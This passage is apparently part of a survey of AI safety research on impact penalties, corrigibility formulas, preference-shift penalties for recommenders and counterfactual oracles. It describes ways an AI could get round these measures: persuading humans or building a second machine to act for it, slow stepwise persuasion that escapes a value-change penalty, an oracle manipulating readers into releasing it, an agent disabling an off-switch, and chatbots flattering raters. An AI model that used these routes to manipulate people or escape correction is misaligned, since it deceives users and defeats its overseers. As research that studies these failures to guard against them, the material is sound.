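The sweeping plan beats doing nothing when 1 − 0.15μ is above zero, so when μ is below about 6.67. The modest plan beats doing nothing only when μ is below 5, and the sweeping plan is better still in that range. The modest plan beats the sweeping plan when μ is above 10, but doing nothing is then better than both. No value of μ makes the AI choose the modest plan, even though it has less impact than the sweeping one.

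This happens because the sweeping plan achieves more per unit of impact (1/0.15, or about 6.67, against 0.5/0.10, or 5). Choosing a task on which the AI can easily score near the maximum can help. If the modest plan had u = 0.95 and everything else stayed the same, the AI would choose it for any μ between 1 and 9.5. But a designer who does not know the available plans cannot tell whether such a range exists or how wide it is. If people would notice and discuss anything the AI did, even the most modest useful plan might have a large impact.

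### Exempting the message

Although they cannot define the bad effects in advance, Armstrong and Levinstein think designers can often specify the good effect they want and exempt it from the penalty. The simplest exemption is for the AI's message, which they call O. They add a second system that sends a random message if the AI is off, so that O could in principle appear either way. The penalty then compares only worlds in which people receive O:

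R = max over w of |P(V_w | X, O) − P(V_w | not-X, O)|

If the AI sends O and also secretly copies itself onto other computers, the copying counts, because it would not have happened if the random system had sent O. But the effects of reading O cancel out, because people read it in both cases.

This exemption leaves influence through the message uncontrolled. Suppose the adviser gives the patient a false success rate and the probability that she chooses surgery rises from 0.40 to 0.70. If the random system had happened to produce the same sentence, the probability would also have been 0.70. The difference is zero, so the adviser is not penalized for the lie. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that the message can still be very dangerous and that the exemption only confines the danger to the message. For an AI that only answers questions, the exemption covers almost everything that could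 influence anyone.

They also consider replacing the random system with a human or a chatbot. People would then expect a sensible message whether or not the AI was on. But without an exemption, the AI would have reason to imitate the substitute perfectly and do nothing more.

A narrower exemption covers the result instead of the message. Suppose an AI picks one of a thousand stocks. If the AI is off, the stock is chosen at random. A year later, the AI's owners announce whether that stock did better than all the others. The penalty compares only worlds in which they announce success. A random choice would succeed one time in a thousand. The AI makes success more likely but must otherwise leave the world as a lucky guess would have left it. This puts some limits on what the advice can do. But if the result were that a user had changed her mind, the change itself would be exempt, and the penalty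 would count only the other effects of how the AI changed her mind.

Exemptions can also let AIs achieve something large together. In another example from the paper, two AIs aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. Each calculates one coordinate on the assumption that the other AI is off, in which case the laser would miss and its work would have little impact. Both are on, so the laser hits. The scheme works only if neither AI finds out about the other. This is also a danger, because many AIs could have a large combined effect even if each had a small one. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making the AIs indifferent to one another's outputs, but they call this a patch, not a proof of safety.

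### Penalties that researchers could test

An AI cannot easily estimate billions of probabilities, so later researchers looked for penalties they could calculate and tested them in gridworlds, which are simulated rooms made of a few squares. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) measures impact by relative reachability, the average loss, across all possible states of the world, in how easily the agent can reach each state compared with the baseline. Breaking a vase makes every state with that vase intact unreachable, and breaking a hundred vases makes more states unreachable.

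The choice of baseline turned out to matter a great deal.

| Baseline | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The world as it was at the start | The agent takes sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a hungry person from eating it |
| The world if the agent had never acted | The agent rescues a vase from the belt, collects its reward and puts the vase back to break |
| The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | On a winding road, skipping an action means a crash, so spilling coffee in the car costs nothing |

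The first two failures occurred in experiments, and Krakovna and colleagues foresaw the third. The second could also happen when an AI gives advice. If the AI's effect is measured against what would have happened had it always stayed silent, it might truthfully persuade a patient to have surgery, collect its reward for informing her, and then have a reason to talk her out of the surgery.

Attainable utility preservation measures how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalise the total change in how well it could achieve them, compared with doing nothing at that moment:

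penalty = sum over goals i of |Q_i(action) − Q_i(nothing)|

Q_i is the best score the agent can expect on goal i afterwards. The penalty counts gains as well as losses, because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. The auxiliary goals can be random, and in one gridworld as few as five were enough to prevent the side effect. The full method passed all five of the researchers' tests. The version of relative reachability they tried failed two: in one it disabled an off-switch, and in the other it put a rescued vase back on the belt.

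Turner and colleagues suggested that designers could lower the penalty's weight until the agent acted effectively, a procedure Armstrong and Levinstein thought unsafe. It worked in the gridworlds, but the agent could do little harm there beyond wedging a crate in a corner or bumping into a simulated person. Those results don't show how wide the range of safe weights would be for an AI with more options.

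*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the method in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of cells grow and die. The researchers measured side effects as damage to green cells that were not part of the agent's task. On one task, the agent with the penalty earned 111% of the reward and caused 39% of the side effects of an agent without it. On another, the penalty removed only about a quarter of the side effects. When they raised the penalty's weight far enough, the agent stopped moving.

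Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) gave a more general analysis in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. They argue that in a world where small actions have large and unpredictable consequences, an impact penalty will either stop an agent from acting at all or be too weak to prevent harm. An agent may change the weather just by moving around, and the penalty has to ignore that but still count causing a hurricane. They conclude that existing impact measures need some notion of value to tell negative effects from neutral and positive ones.

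### Getting round the penalty by persuasion

In 2023, Naiff and Goel still considered the choice of μ an open problem, even for a designer who had the right penalty. They also pointed out that the newer penalties, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, measure what the agent itself can do. Armstrong had shown that an agent forbidden to gain power could build a second machine and let that gain power instead. Naiff and Goel added that the agent could also convince a human to do its bidding. The penalty would then give the AI a reason to manipulate people, because their actions would not count as its own. A penalty on changes to facts about the world is less open to this trick, because it applies no matter who makes them.

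Every version also relies on the AI's own predictions, so an AI could lower its penalty by predicting that its actions will have little impact, even if that prediction is wrong. Naiff and Goel found little research on this problem.

### Newer ways to set the weight

Recent work mostly keeps the same structure and changes how the penalty trades off against the task. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), the agent first satisfies several safety requirements, including minimizing an attainable-utility penalty, and pursues its task only among the options that remain. This removes the need to choose μ, but in the example with three plans the agent would always choose to do nothing.

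*Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) instead penalises changes to every variable except those the agent is learning to control. It sets the penalty's weight by hand, at 10 for two training methods and 2 for a third. The method resembles Armstrong and Levinstein's idea of permitting the intended effect, but it needs a world that designers can divide into listed variables. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) makes a related criticism of impact measures in general, that they suit simple environments such as gridworlds and are hard to apply where an agent cannot observe the whole situation.

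A weight can also change with experience. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes a method that raises the weight after a bad outcome and lowers it slightly after each safe one, which keeps the long-run rate of bad outcomes at or below a chosen target. If the method were applied to the three plans, with the sweeping plan counted as a bad outcome and a target of 5%, the weight would hover around 6.67. The AI would do nothing about nineteen times in twenty, carry out the sweeping plan the other time, and still never choose the modest plan. This would meet the target, but that would be little comfort if the sweeping plan could not be undone.

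Other researchers penalise only harm. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the utility of an action as its outcome minus a weight times its harm rate, compared with a reference action. Surgery might have a good expected outcome for early-stage patients and still receive a penalty, because some of them would have had a better life with a less invasive treatment. This provides a definition of "negative", which Armstrong and Levinstein could not define, but only because somebody has already decided how to score the outcomes.

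Penalizing harm can make AI agents help less, even when the harm is well defined. In experiments in *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents could do favours for one another that harmed an absent team. Among favours designed as traps, a penalty on such harm reduced its rate from 43.9% to 24.1%. The penalty also reduced the share of requests that agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, so part of the improvement came from helping less.

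*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses the no-AI baseline to grade outcomes. Its first reference point is the value of the world if nobody deploys the AI, and any outcome below that is harmful. A robot that knocks over a vase causes harm but not a catastrophe, so the paper adds a second, usually far lower point: the value of a simple course of events unrelated to human preferences. If the first point is 100 and the second is 0, breaking a vase might leave the world at 99, while an AI that leaves it at 10 has destroyed most of what made the world good for people. Both points are measured in terms of human preferences, so the grading requires the theory of value that a penalty on physical change was supposed to make unnecessary.

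## Requiring no effect on what people value

A designer who is mainly worried about manipulation could narrow the no-effect condition from the whole world to people's values. The AI could then change share prices, hospital admissions and people's plans, as long as people ended up valuing the same things as they would have without it. In 2024, Max Harms included a condition of this kind in a formula for corrigibility. By his definition, an AI is corrigible if it reliably helps the person in charge of it, whom he calls the principal, to correct its flaws and mistakes. The formula multiplies two quantities:

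corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) × sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀))

Here π is the AI's policy, the complete rule for how it acts, and π₀ is the null policy. Empowerment is how much more power the principal has under π than under π₀. V is what the principal values, and sim measures how similar the probability distributions over V are under the two policies. It ranges from 1, when the distributions are identical, to 0, when they do not overlap. Harms suggests exp(−D) as one possible measure, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

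### Why empowerment is not enough

Harms counts people as powerful if they get what they want by acting on their wishes. His example is a queen who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50, and who orders her favourite 90% of the time. Her power over her diet is the average value of what she eats, minus the average if her orders expressed randomly chosen tastes. If her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time, her power is about 31. If they always obey, it rises above 56. If they ignore her orders, read her face and always bring her favourite, it falls to zero, because nothing she does affects what she eats.

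The full measure averages over many values that a principal might have, not just the ones she actually has. Harms designed it this way because an AI could otherwise raise its score by making people's values more random. But this also means that changing the principal's actual values does not lower the AI's score. An AI that only maximised empowerment would rewrite her values whenever that gave her more power, and the similarity factor is meant to discourage this. In 2025, Harms reported that the subtraction in his definition of power could reward an AI for making the world terrible by most standards. The similarity factor would not prevent this, since an AI can ruin the world without changing anyone's values.

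The factor discourages changes in values but does not forbid them. Suppose that without the AI, the principal is equally likely to end up wanting children or not. Under one policy, the AI makes it 99% likely that she wants them. With Harms's suggested measure, the similarity is 0.53, so if this policy gives her 25 units of empowerment, it scores about 13. A policy that gives her 10 units and leaves her values alone scores 10, so the AI would choose the policy that changes her values.

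An AI could also decide the matter for her and keep a perfect similarity score by tossing a coin and talking her into whichever answer came up. The score would stay perfect because the formula compares only the probabilities of her reaching each answer, which would still be 50%, as under the null policy. It doesn't compare what happens to her in a particular case.

### A penalty on philosophy lessons

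Suppose the principal is equally likely to give up meat or keep eating it, and a course on the history of ethics makes it 80% likely that she wants to give it up. The similarity is then 0.82, and it would be the same if the AI had produced that shift by hypnosis. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* recounts Harms's admission that his rule discourages even conversations about the history of philosophy, because he had no formula that singled out objectionable changes. He also saw a risk that the AI would brainwash the principal into unlearning whatever it had taught her, much as the agent in one gridworld put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt.

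Byrnes thinks Harms understates the problem, because even plain facts can change what people want. Harms's distinction between plans and terminal goals answers this only if V leaves plans out. In the queen's case, V is a score for each food. If the AI truthfully tells her that the pizza is mouldy, her score for pizza falls, and the AI's similarity score falls too. If V instead recorded how much she cares about taste and health, the same news would not change V. So somebody has to decide which of a person's wishes are basic.

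### Manipulation by other people

Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, pointed out that the rule also prevents an AI from protecting its principal against manipulation by others. If a propagandist would have changed her values had the AI done nothing, an AI that stops him makes her values differ from that baseline. The rule seemed to forbid this even if she had asked for protection.

Harms agreed and thought the problem was worse. The AI could not even let her use a general tool, such as a fortress, to keep propagandists out. In the extreme case, it might manipulate her itself, on behalf of the people who would have manipulated her without it.

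Dai also asked what the world would be like under the null policy. Harms had already noticed part of this difficulty, which is that if an AI never did anything, its owner would probably switch it off and build another. If the replacement would have changed the owner's values over the following years, the actual AI would have to make the same changes to match the baseline.

Dai was disappointed mainly because corrigibility had seemed to offer a way to avoid understanding human values. He saw almost no progress on preventing an AI from manipulating those values. Harms conceded that his AI would need at least a rough understanding of people's values to know how to leave them alone, but he still thought it an advantage that designers would not have to supply that understanding beforehand.

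Harms would rather train an AI on examples than on his formula. He would start with uncontroversial examples of manipulation in a few familiar tasks, and train the AI to be passive everywhere else until experiments justified giving it more freedom. Dai worried that such examples would mix several ideas of manipulation, and that chance would determine which one the AI learned.

### One minute at a time

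To deal with both of Dai's objections, Harms proposed comparing the two policies over a single short step. If a quantum coin gave the AI a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of freezing each minute, the baseline would be what the principal would value if the AI froze for this one minute, which is roughly what she values now. The AI could build her a fortress on request, because during any one minute her values would be almost the same whether it kept working or froze. Over the years her values might come to differ greatly from those of someone whose AI had never acted, but the rule would no longer count that difference.

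The rule would not count slow persuasion either. Suppose an AI raises the chance that someone holds a certain value from 50% to 90%. If it does this in one step, the similarity is 0.69. If it does it in 400 steps of 0.1 percentage points each, the similarity at every step is above 0.9999, and the product of all 400 is about 0.999. For small changes, the divergence grows with the square of the change, so splitting a large change into many small ones removes nearly all of the penalty. The supervisor who approved fifty small proposals had the same problem, because her standard moved each time.

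Delayed influence incurs an even smaller penalty. A book the AI recommends today may change what someone values next month, but it changes almost nothing in the first minute.

In Harms's defence, an AI that cares only about the present minute has no reason to plan a slow campaign, because it gains nothing from the result. But influence can accumulate without a plan. GPT-4o moved people's opinions on feminism although nobody had told it to, and a small shift in every conversation could add up. Harms also considered making the AI care about a longer period, so that it would avoid manipulating the principal's past and future selves. That would prevent more of this gradual influence, but it would bring back the problem of the fortress. Protection and persuasion can both take months, so no choice of period will reliably permit one and forbid the other.

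### An allowance for influence

One commenter suggested allowing some influence, depending on the instruction, instead of aiming for none. If the principal says "teach me about philosophy", the AI should neither try to stop her from ever changing her mind nor steer her with carefully chosen explanations. It would consider simple ways of carrying out the instruction and avoid those with an unusually large influence on her values. It could still protect her safety and her ability to communicate, and it would ask if it was unsure how much influence she wanted.

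Harms thought something like this might work but worried about how the AI would use its allowance. Suppose a propagandist gives resources to any AI that brainwashes its principal. The AI might teach her philosophy in a way that doesn't change her mind, and use the whole allowance to influence her as the propagandist wants. The commenter replied that both the kind and the amount of influence should be ordinary for the task, and added that the AI should sometimes tell the principal about such an offer, since she might want to accept it. A smoker, for example, might be happy for his insurance company to pay him to quit.

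The allowance improves on the null policy because it permits teaching. A limit on the amount of influence alone could not distinguish the lie from the true success rate in the surgery example, since both had equal effects, so the allowance relies mainly on its requirement about the kind of influence. The allowance also depends on what counts as ordinary. Ordinary advertising includes a good deal of manipulation, and an AI that exerts an ordinary amount of influence in each conversation may still exert an extraordinary amount in total if it talks to millions of people.

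### Estimating the baseline

These rules assume that somebody can estimate what people would value if the AI acted differently. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, had already tried to do this for recommender systems, which can increase engagement by changing users' tastes.

The researchers train a neural network on records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose. The network learns to infer preferences that would explain each choice, given an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices. The researchers can then simulate how users' preferences would develop under a new recommender before anyone deploys it.

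The researchers compare the results with two baselines. One is the user's initial preferences, which they call a very crude standard because people change their minds anyway. The other is what they call natural preference shifts, which would ideally be the changes in someone who could take in all the available content without a recommender selecting any of it. Since no such person exists, they use the preferences people would develop if a recommender picked items at random.

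The penalised recommender's objective is to maximise the sum of three scores: how much users like the items they choose, how much they would have liked those items with their initial preferences, and how much they would have liked them with their "natural" preferences. This is looser than a no-effect condition, because the recommender may change someone's tastes as long as the items would have appealed to them anyway.

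Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, because nobody can directly observe a real person's preferences. They designed the simulation so that users with certain preferences chose more predictably, which meant recommenders could score higher by pushing users towards those preferences. The table gives each recommender's total scores, averaged over 1,000 simulated users.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | "Natural" preferences |
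|---|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |
| Considers only the next choice, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Considers only the next choice, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |

Without the penalty, the recommender that planned ahead made users enjoy items they would originally have been indifferent to. The penalty largely prevented this, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, though a company that sells advertising might disagree. The penalty also worked when the researchers trained the recommender entirely on their learned model of users, which matters because experimenting on real people could harm them.

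These results show that the method can work when the simulated users behave roughly as the researchers assume. Carroll and colleagues caution that real people's preferences probably change in more complicated ways. Even the random recommender moved users' preferences, in the opposite direction from the unpenalised recommenders. Which changes count as natural also depends on the catalogue, so if most of the available videos promoted conspiracy theories, a growing taste for conspiracy theories might count as natural.

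### Which self should the AI serve?

Knowing exactly how people would change does not settle which changes an AI should make. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of a woman who asks her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order some. For an assistant trained to maximise her satisfaction, soothing her worries about her health might be easier than keeping her on a diet. She would then be satisfied with an outcome that might have horrified her when she made the first request.

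To analyse such cases, the researchers extend the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent repeatedly acts, changes the state of the world and receives a reward. In their version, the reward for an action also depends on the person's "cognitive state" θ, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person judges the action. The AI's actions can change θ. The AI influences the person if

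P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π₀)

This definition compares the whole sequence of cognitive states with the sequence under the null policy, so it would catch the slow persuasion that a one-minute comparison misses.

In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Beforehand, Bob rates being shown them at −100, but afterwards he rates each further showing at +100. If the AI adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the total is zero after two showings and positive after three. An AI that plans more than two steps ahead will therefore always convert him.

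Most people would say that Bob's first opinion is the one that counts. But Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers also fit a different story, in which the influence seems desirable. Their equations do not contain the information needed to decide between the two stories.

They compare eight rules for which version of a person the AI should try to please.

| Rule | Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
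|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | The AI converts Bob |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Any influence pays if the person finally approves |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | The AI may keep people from changing their minds |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | The AI cannot help people improve on that course, and may still influence them badly |
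| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with all influence forbidden | In most of the examples, the AI does nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, with no thought for later steps | The AI plans poorly and may still choose clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person that designers consider correct | Designers have to choose the version, and the AI may still change the person |
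| ParetoUD | Every version of the person that could come about | Often the AI can only do nothing |

Some of these failures are surprising. An AI that serves only a person's initial wishes can still have a reason to change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek has always wanted to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his initial wishes will encourage him to become a poet and keep encouraging him while he is miserable, changing what he wants so that he gets what he wanted at first.

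Planning only one step ahead does not remove the incentive either. Clickbait gets an immediate click but loses the user's trust later, so an AI that ignores the future will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not. YouTube experimented with longer planning partly for this reason. But longer planning also makes converting Bob worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person can change only once, irreversibly. If the AI can get a higher average rating after the change than it ever could without it, an AI that maximizes total ratings over a long enough period will always cause the change.

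They also argue that the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles the final-reward rule, because people rate an answer after reading it. A chatbot can then earn a better rating by flattering the rater, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

Constrained real-time reward is the no-effect condition. It prevents all influence, but because θ includes beliefs and emotions, it also rules out most of what a tutor or therapy chatbot is meant to do. In most of the examples, the best permitted policy is to do nothing.

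The researchers propose ParetoUD as an improvement. It permits influence if every version of the person would rate the AI's policy at least as highly as the null policy. From the policies that pass, it chooses one that cannot be improved for one version without making it worse for another. Designers do not have to say which influence is legitimate. A language tutor could pass if the student would be glad of the lessons both as a beginner and as a fluent speaker. Bob's original self objects to the conspiracy theories, so the AI leaves him alone.

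The drawback is that each version of a person has a veto, including versions that are possible only because the AI could create them. If a more persuasive AI could turn someone into a fanatic who rejects all help, the fanatic's objections would count too. A more capable AI might then have fewer acceptable actions.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight rules either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their small, invented examples show that a rule can fail but not how often it would fail with real users, and someone might still find a ninth rule that does better. On the other hand, they assumed that the AI already knows what every version of the person wants and how its actions will change that person, while real designers would know much less. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without a theory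 of which version of a person to serve.

Their model also lets a person rate what the AI does but not the change from one cognitive state to another, which people consider when they judge influence. The smoker who asks an AI to nag him can rate the nagging, but he has no direct way to say he wants to become someone who doesn't crave cigarettes. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding preferences about such changes in future work, because these preferences might help distinguish changes that people welcome from those an AI imposes on them.

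## Removing the aim of influencing instead of the influence

Penalising every change in what people value leaves an AI little room to teach or advise. A no-aim condition, like the one Armstrong proposed for Petrov's butler, allows the influence but removes the AI's reason to seek it. Armstrong and O'Rourke worked out a design of this kind, the counterfactual oracle, for an AI that only answers questions.

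The assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. The oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible answers would eventually lead people to release it, and release would bring it the highest reward it can get. An ordinary oracle would therefore give that answer. If engineers always switched the oracle off before anyone saw its answer, it would gain nothing by manipulating readers or by answering well, so its answers would be useless. The counterfactual oracle also gains nothing by manipulating readers, but it is rewarded for being right.

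### A reward for answers that nobody reads

Suppose people want to know some quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months, and the oracle gives an answer o. A random draw then settles what happens next:

- Usually, the oracle shuts down at once with a reward of zero, and people read the answer afterwards.
- Occasionally, an erasure event E occurs. Nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits three months, looks up the actual price and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.

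The oracle's reward is therefore

R = I_E · S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if an erasure event occurs and 0 if it does not. S is a proper scoring rule, which is a way of marking forecasts that gives the best expected mark to a forecaster who states the true expected value of F. A common one is minus the squared error, −(F − o)². If F is equally likely to be 4 or 8, an answer of 6 scores −4 either way. An answer of 8 scores 0 half the time and −16 the other half, which averages −8. In general, the expected score is

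−(variance of F) − (E(F) − o)²

If the answer cannot affect F, the oracle cannot change the first term, and it makes the second term zero by answering E(F).

The oracle scores only when an erasure event occurs, so its expected reward is the probability of E multiplied by its expected score given E. The probability is a constant that the oracle cannot change, which leaves only the score. And since nobody reads the answer when E occurs, the answer cannot affect F:

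E(F | E, o) = E(F | E)

The left side is the expected value of F given an erasure event and a particular answer, and the right side is its expected value given the erasure event alone. Because the two sides are equal for every possible answer o, the oracle does best by answering E(F | E), the value it expects F to take in a world where nobody sees the answer. The oracle would earn nothing by writing a message that persuaded people to release it, because it can earn a reward only when nobody reads the answer. If people can read the answer, the oracle has already shut down with a reward of zero.

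An invented example shows what this equality prevents. Suppose a bank will end the year with deposits of either 90 million or 110 million, with equal probability, unless a trusted oracle forecasts that it will fail. If it does, customers rush to withdraw their money and deposits fall to zero. Suppose also that engineers score the oracle by squared error on forecasts that people read. A forecast of 100 is off by 10 and scores −100. A forecast of 0 ruins the bank, which makes the forecast exactly right, so it scores 0. An oracle that aimed only for accuracy would therefore ruin the bank. Under the counterfactual reward, the oracle is scored only when customers don't see its forecast, so a forecast of 0 scores about −10,000 and the oracle forecasts 100.

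The design does not limit the length of an answer. People can ask many questions at once and add up the scores, or ask which outcome is most likely and how likely it is.

### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small scale. They trained a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When an erasure event occurred, the first company made a profit of 25, the second 24, and so on down to 0 for the last. When investors and customers could read the prediction, it was partly self-fulfilling, and the company made 70% of the profit it would otherwise have made plus 60% of the predicted profit.

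The network learned only from erasure events. Its error fell to zero on those events, but not on the predictions that people read. Under the rule, someone who reads a correct counterfactual prediction raises the company's profit by 30%, so the average squared error on these predictions levels off at about 19 across the 26 companies.

The twentieth company makes a profit of 6 if nobody reads the prediction. If people read it, the profit is 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × prediction, or 4.2 + 0.6 × prediction.

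| Prediction | Profit after people read it | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 6, the counterfactual answer | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| 7.8, the profit that followed the first prediction | 8.88 | 1.08 |
| 10.5, the self-confirming answer | 10.5 | 0 |

An oracle rewarded for accuracy when people read its predictions would settle on 10.5, the only prediction that equals the profit it produces. To be accurate, it would have to raise the profit by 75%. The counterfactual oracle also influences the company, since its readers raise the profit from 6 to 7.8. But it predicts 6 because that would have been the profit if nobody had read the prediction, and it would still predict 6 if readers reacted very differently.

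Removing the aim reduced the influence in this case, but doing so can also increase the influence. Suppose that 100 people will catch a disease if nobody publishes a forecast, and that for every two cases forecast, people take enough precautions to prevent one. The accuracy-seeking oracle forecasts about 67 cases, which proves correct because people prevent the other 33. The counterfactual oracle forecasts 100, so people take more precautions and only 50 fall ill. It has more influence than the accuracy-seeking oracle and is much less accurate, though most people would prefer the result.

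*Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) showed that the design does not need a reward. An AI that predicts the next item in a series of observations can do the same job if its designers tell it to assume that an erasure event has occurred. Armstrong thinks its answers are also easier to interpret. A counterfactual prediction describes what would have happened if nobody had seen it, whereas a self-confirming prediction could be almost anything, and finding it requires a very good understanding of how the world reacts.

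Designers can also ask the same system for both predictions, and Armstrong suggests using the gap between them as a measure of how manipulative a prediction could be. For the twentieth company, the gap is 10.5 − 6 = 4.5. In the disease example it is 33, even though people are only responding sensibly to a warning, without deception or pressure. The gap therefore measures how much a forecast can influence its own outcome, and somebody still has to judge whether that influence is undue.

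### What has to hold for the design to work

People can ask a counterfactual oracle only questions whose answers a machine can score without anyone reading them. Armstrong and O'Rourke use the question of whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle is rewarded for answering it well only if, whenever an erasure event occurs, doctors try the treatment and the scoring system receives the result. In the case of the patient deciding about surgery, some patients would have to have the operation without seeing the forecast, and scoring would have to wait years until it was known how long they lived. If patients without a forecast always chose radiation, nobody would learn how surgery would have gone. A question such as "What should I do?" is worse still, because no later measurement can be compared with the answer.

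The answer also describes a world in which people did not read it. That is often what someone wants from a warning. It is less useful to an investor who needs to know what the twentieth company will actually earn, because the oracle's answer is 6 and the true figure is 7.8. She could work out the 7.8 herself if she knew the rule for how readers react, but outside an experiment she would rarely know it.

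The automatic scorer must be immune to influence, or the oracle could influence the scorer instead of a person. A program that judges the quality of an essay is much easier to exploit than one that subtracts one number from another, so the safest questions are those with short numerical answers.

The oracle's objective must also cover only the present question. If it included the scores on later questions, the oracle would have an incentive to give answers that made those questions easier, for instance by making its readers more predictable. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore end the oracle's task, which they call an episode, when the oracle shuts down or receives its score. The oracle must also be unable to foresee the random draw. If it could predict that people would read a particular answer, every answer would earn it zero, and it would have no incentive to give the true one.

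Learning can be slow too. The network with 26 companies learned nothing from the answers people read. If erasure happens once in every hundred questions, an oracle that needs 2,000 scored answers must answer about 200,000 questions. More frequent erasure would speed up learning, but people would lose more of the answers they asked for.

A further problem arises when people consult more than one oracle. Suppose an erasure event hides the first oracle's prediction for the twentieth company, so the company's owners ask a second oracle, which predicts 6. After they read that answer, the profit becomes 7.8. The scorer marks the first oracle against 7.8, so it learns to predict 7.8. If the second oracle learns in the same way from occasions when people read the first one's answers, it moves to 8.88. Both predictions keep rising towards 10.5, the self-confirming answer, even though neither oracle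 is ever rewarded for influencing its own readers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure event. The useful quantity is the expected value of F if nobody reads either answer, E(F | E₁, E₂), but the first oracle estimates only E(F | E₁). A single owner can follow this rule, but rival banks that each ran an oracle to forecast the same market would have to agree to hide their answers at the same moments. A bank that thought the others might cheat would expect to lose money by hiding its own answer.

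### Limiting how much an answer can contain

Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a low-bandwidth oracle, for questions whose answers can't be scored unless someone reads them. People read every answer, but the oracle has to choose from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. In the extreme case it can say only yes or no, and either word is very unlikely to persuade anyone to release it.

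People see this oracle's answer and act on it before the reward arrives, so it can handle questions where they will recognise a good answer only after acting on it. For example, they could ask which research project to fund, fund both the oracle's choice and another picked at random, and reward the oracle by how much better its choice turned out. But the oracle can then earn more reward by influencing the outcome. It is therefore best suited to questions where announcing the answer does not change which answer is best, and worst suited to those where naming an unlikely possibility makes it likely, such as which share will rise most this week.

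The list limits the amount of influence but not its kind. If designers trust messages of up to five bits, the oracle has 32 to choose from. Two such oracles could each supply half of a ten-bit answer, which is one of 1,024 possibilities. They could also each supply half of a dangerous message, unless somebody can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. Even a short message can matter a great deal. A patient who trusts her adviser may need only the word "surgery" to make up her mind.

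### Cutting one route and leaving the others

An oracle influences the world mainly through its readers, so hiding the answer removes nearly all of its influence at once. An AI that acts in the world has many routes of influence, and its designers may want to remove its interest in only some of them. Armstrong extended the idea to this case. Call the forbidden route b, and choose a default action â, such as doing nothing. The AI scores each possible action a as if b had turned out the way it would have under the default:

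score(a) = sum over β of P(b = β | â) × E(S | b = β, a)

The sum runs over every value β that b could take. The probabilities come from the default action â, so the AI cannot improve its score by changing them. Replacing â with a in the formula would give the ordinary expected score, and the AI would again have a reason to use the forbidden route. The counterfactual oracle is the special case in which b is whether people read the prediction.

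Holtman (2021) generalises the same approach in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*. His agent models a world that deliberately differs from the real one, works out which action would be best there, and then takes that action in the real one. He uses this method to design an emergency stop button and a terminal through which people can correct the agent's goals while it runs. The method suppresses the agent's incentive to manipulate the people correcting it.

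Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, apply the idea to AIs that act repeatedly. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. A person's political beliefs are an example. Designers may have no defensible ranking of political beliefs, or may not trust themselves to write one down. They don't need one if the AI doesn't aim for people to hold any particular beliefs.

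A causal influence diagram, with its arrows from causes to effects, can reveal such an interest. For a system that recommends videos and earns a reward for clicks, the diagram includes two routes:

recommendation → the user's loyalty to the site → later clicks

recommendation → the user's tastes → later clicks

The system can have an incentive to change both users' loyalty and their tastes, because both affect its reward. Farquhar and colleagues think it is fine for a site to earn loyalty by giving a good service but wrong for it to change people's tastes to get clicks. So in the model that the AI uses to evaluate its actions, they keep the route through loyalty and cut the one through tastes. The AI then chooses the action that would earn the most reward if the user's tastes developed as they would have under a default action. They call this a path-specific objective.

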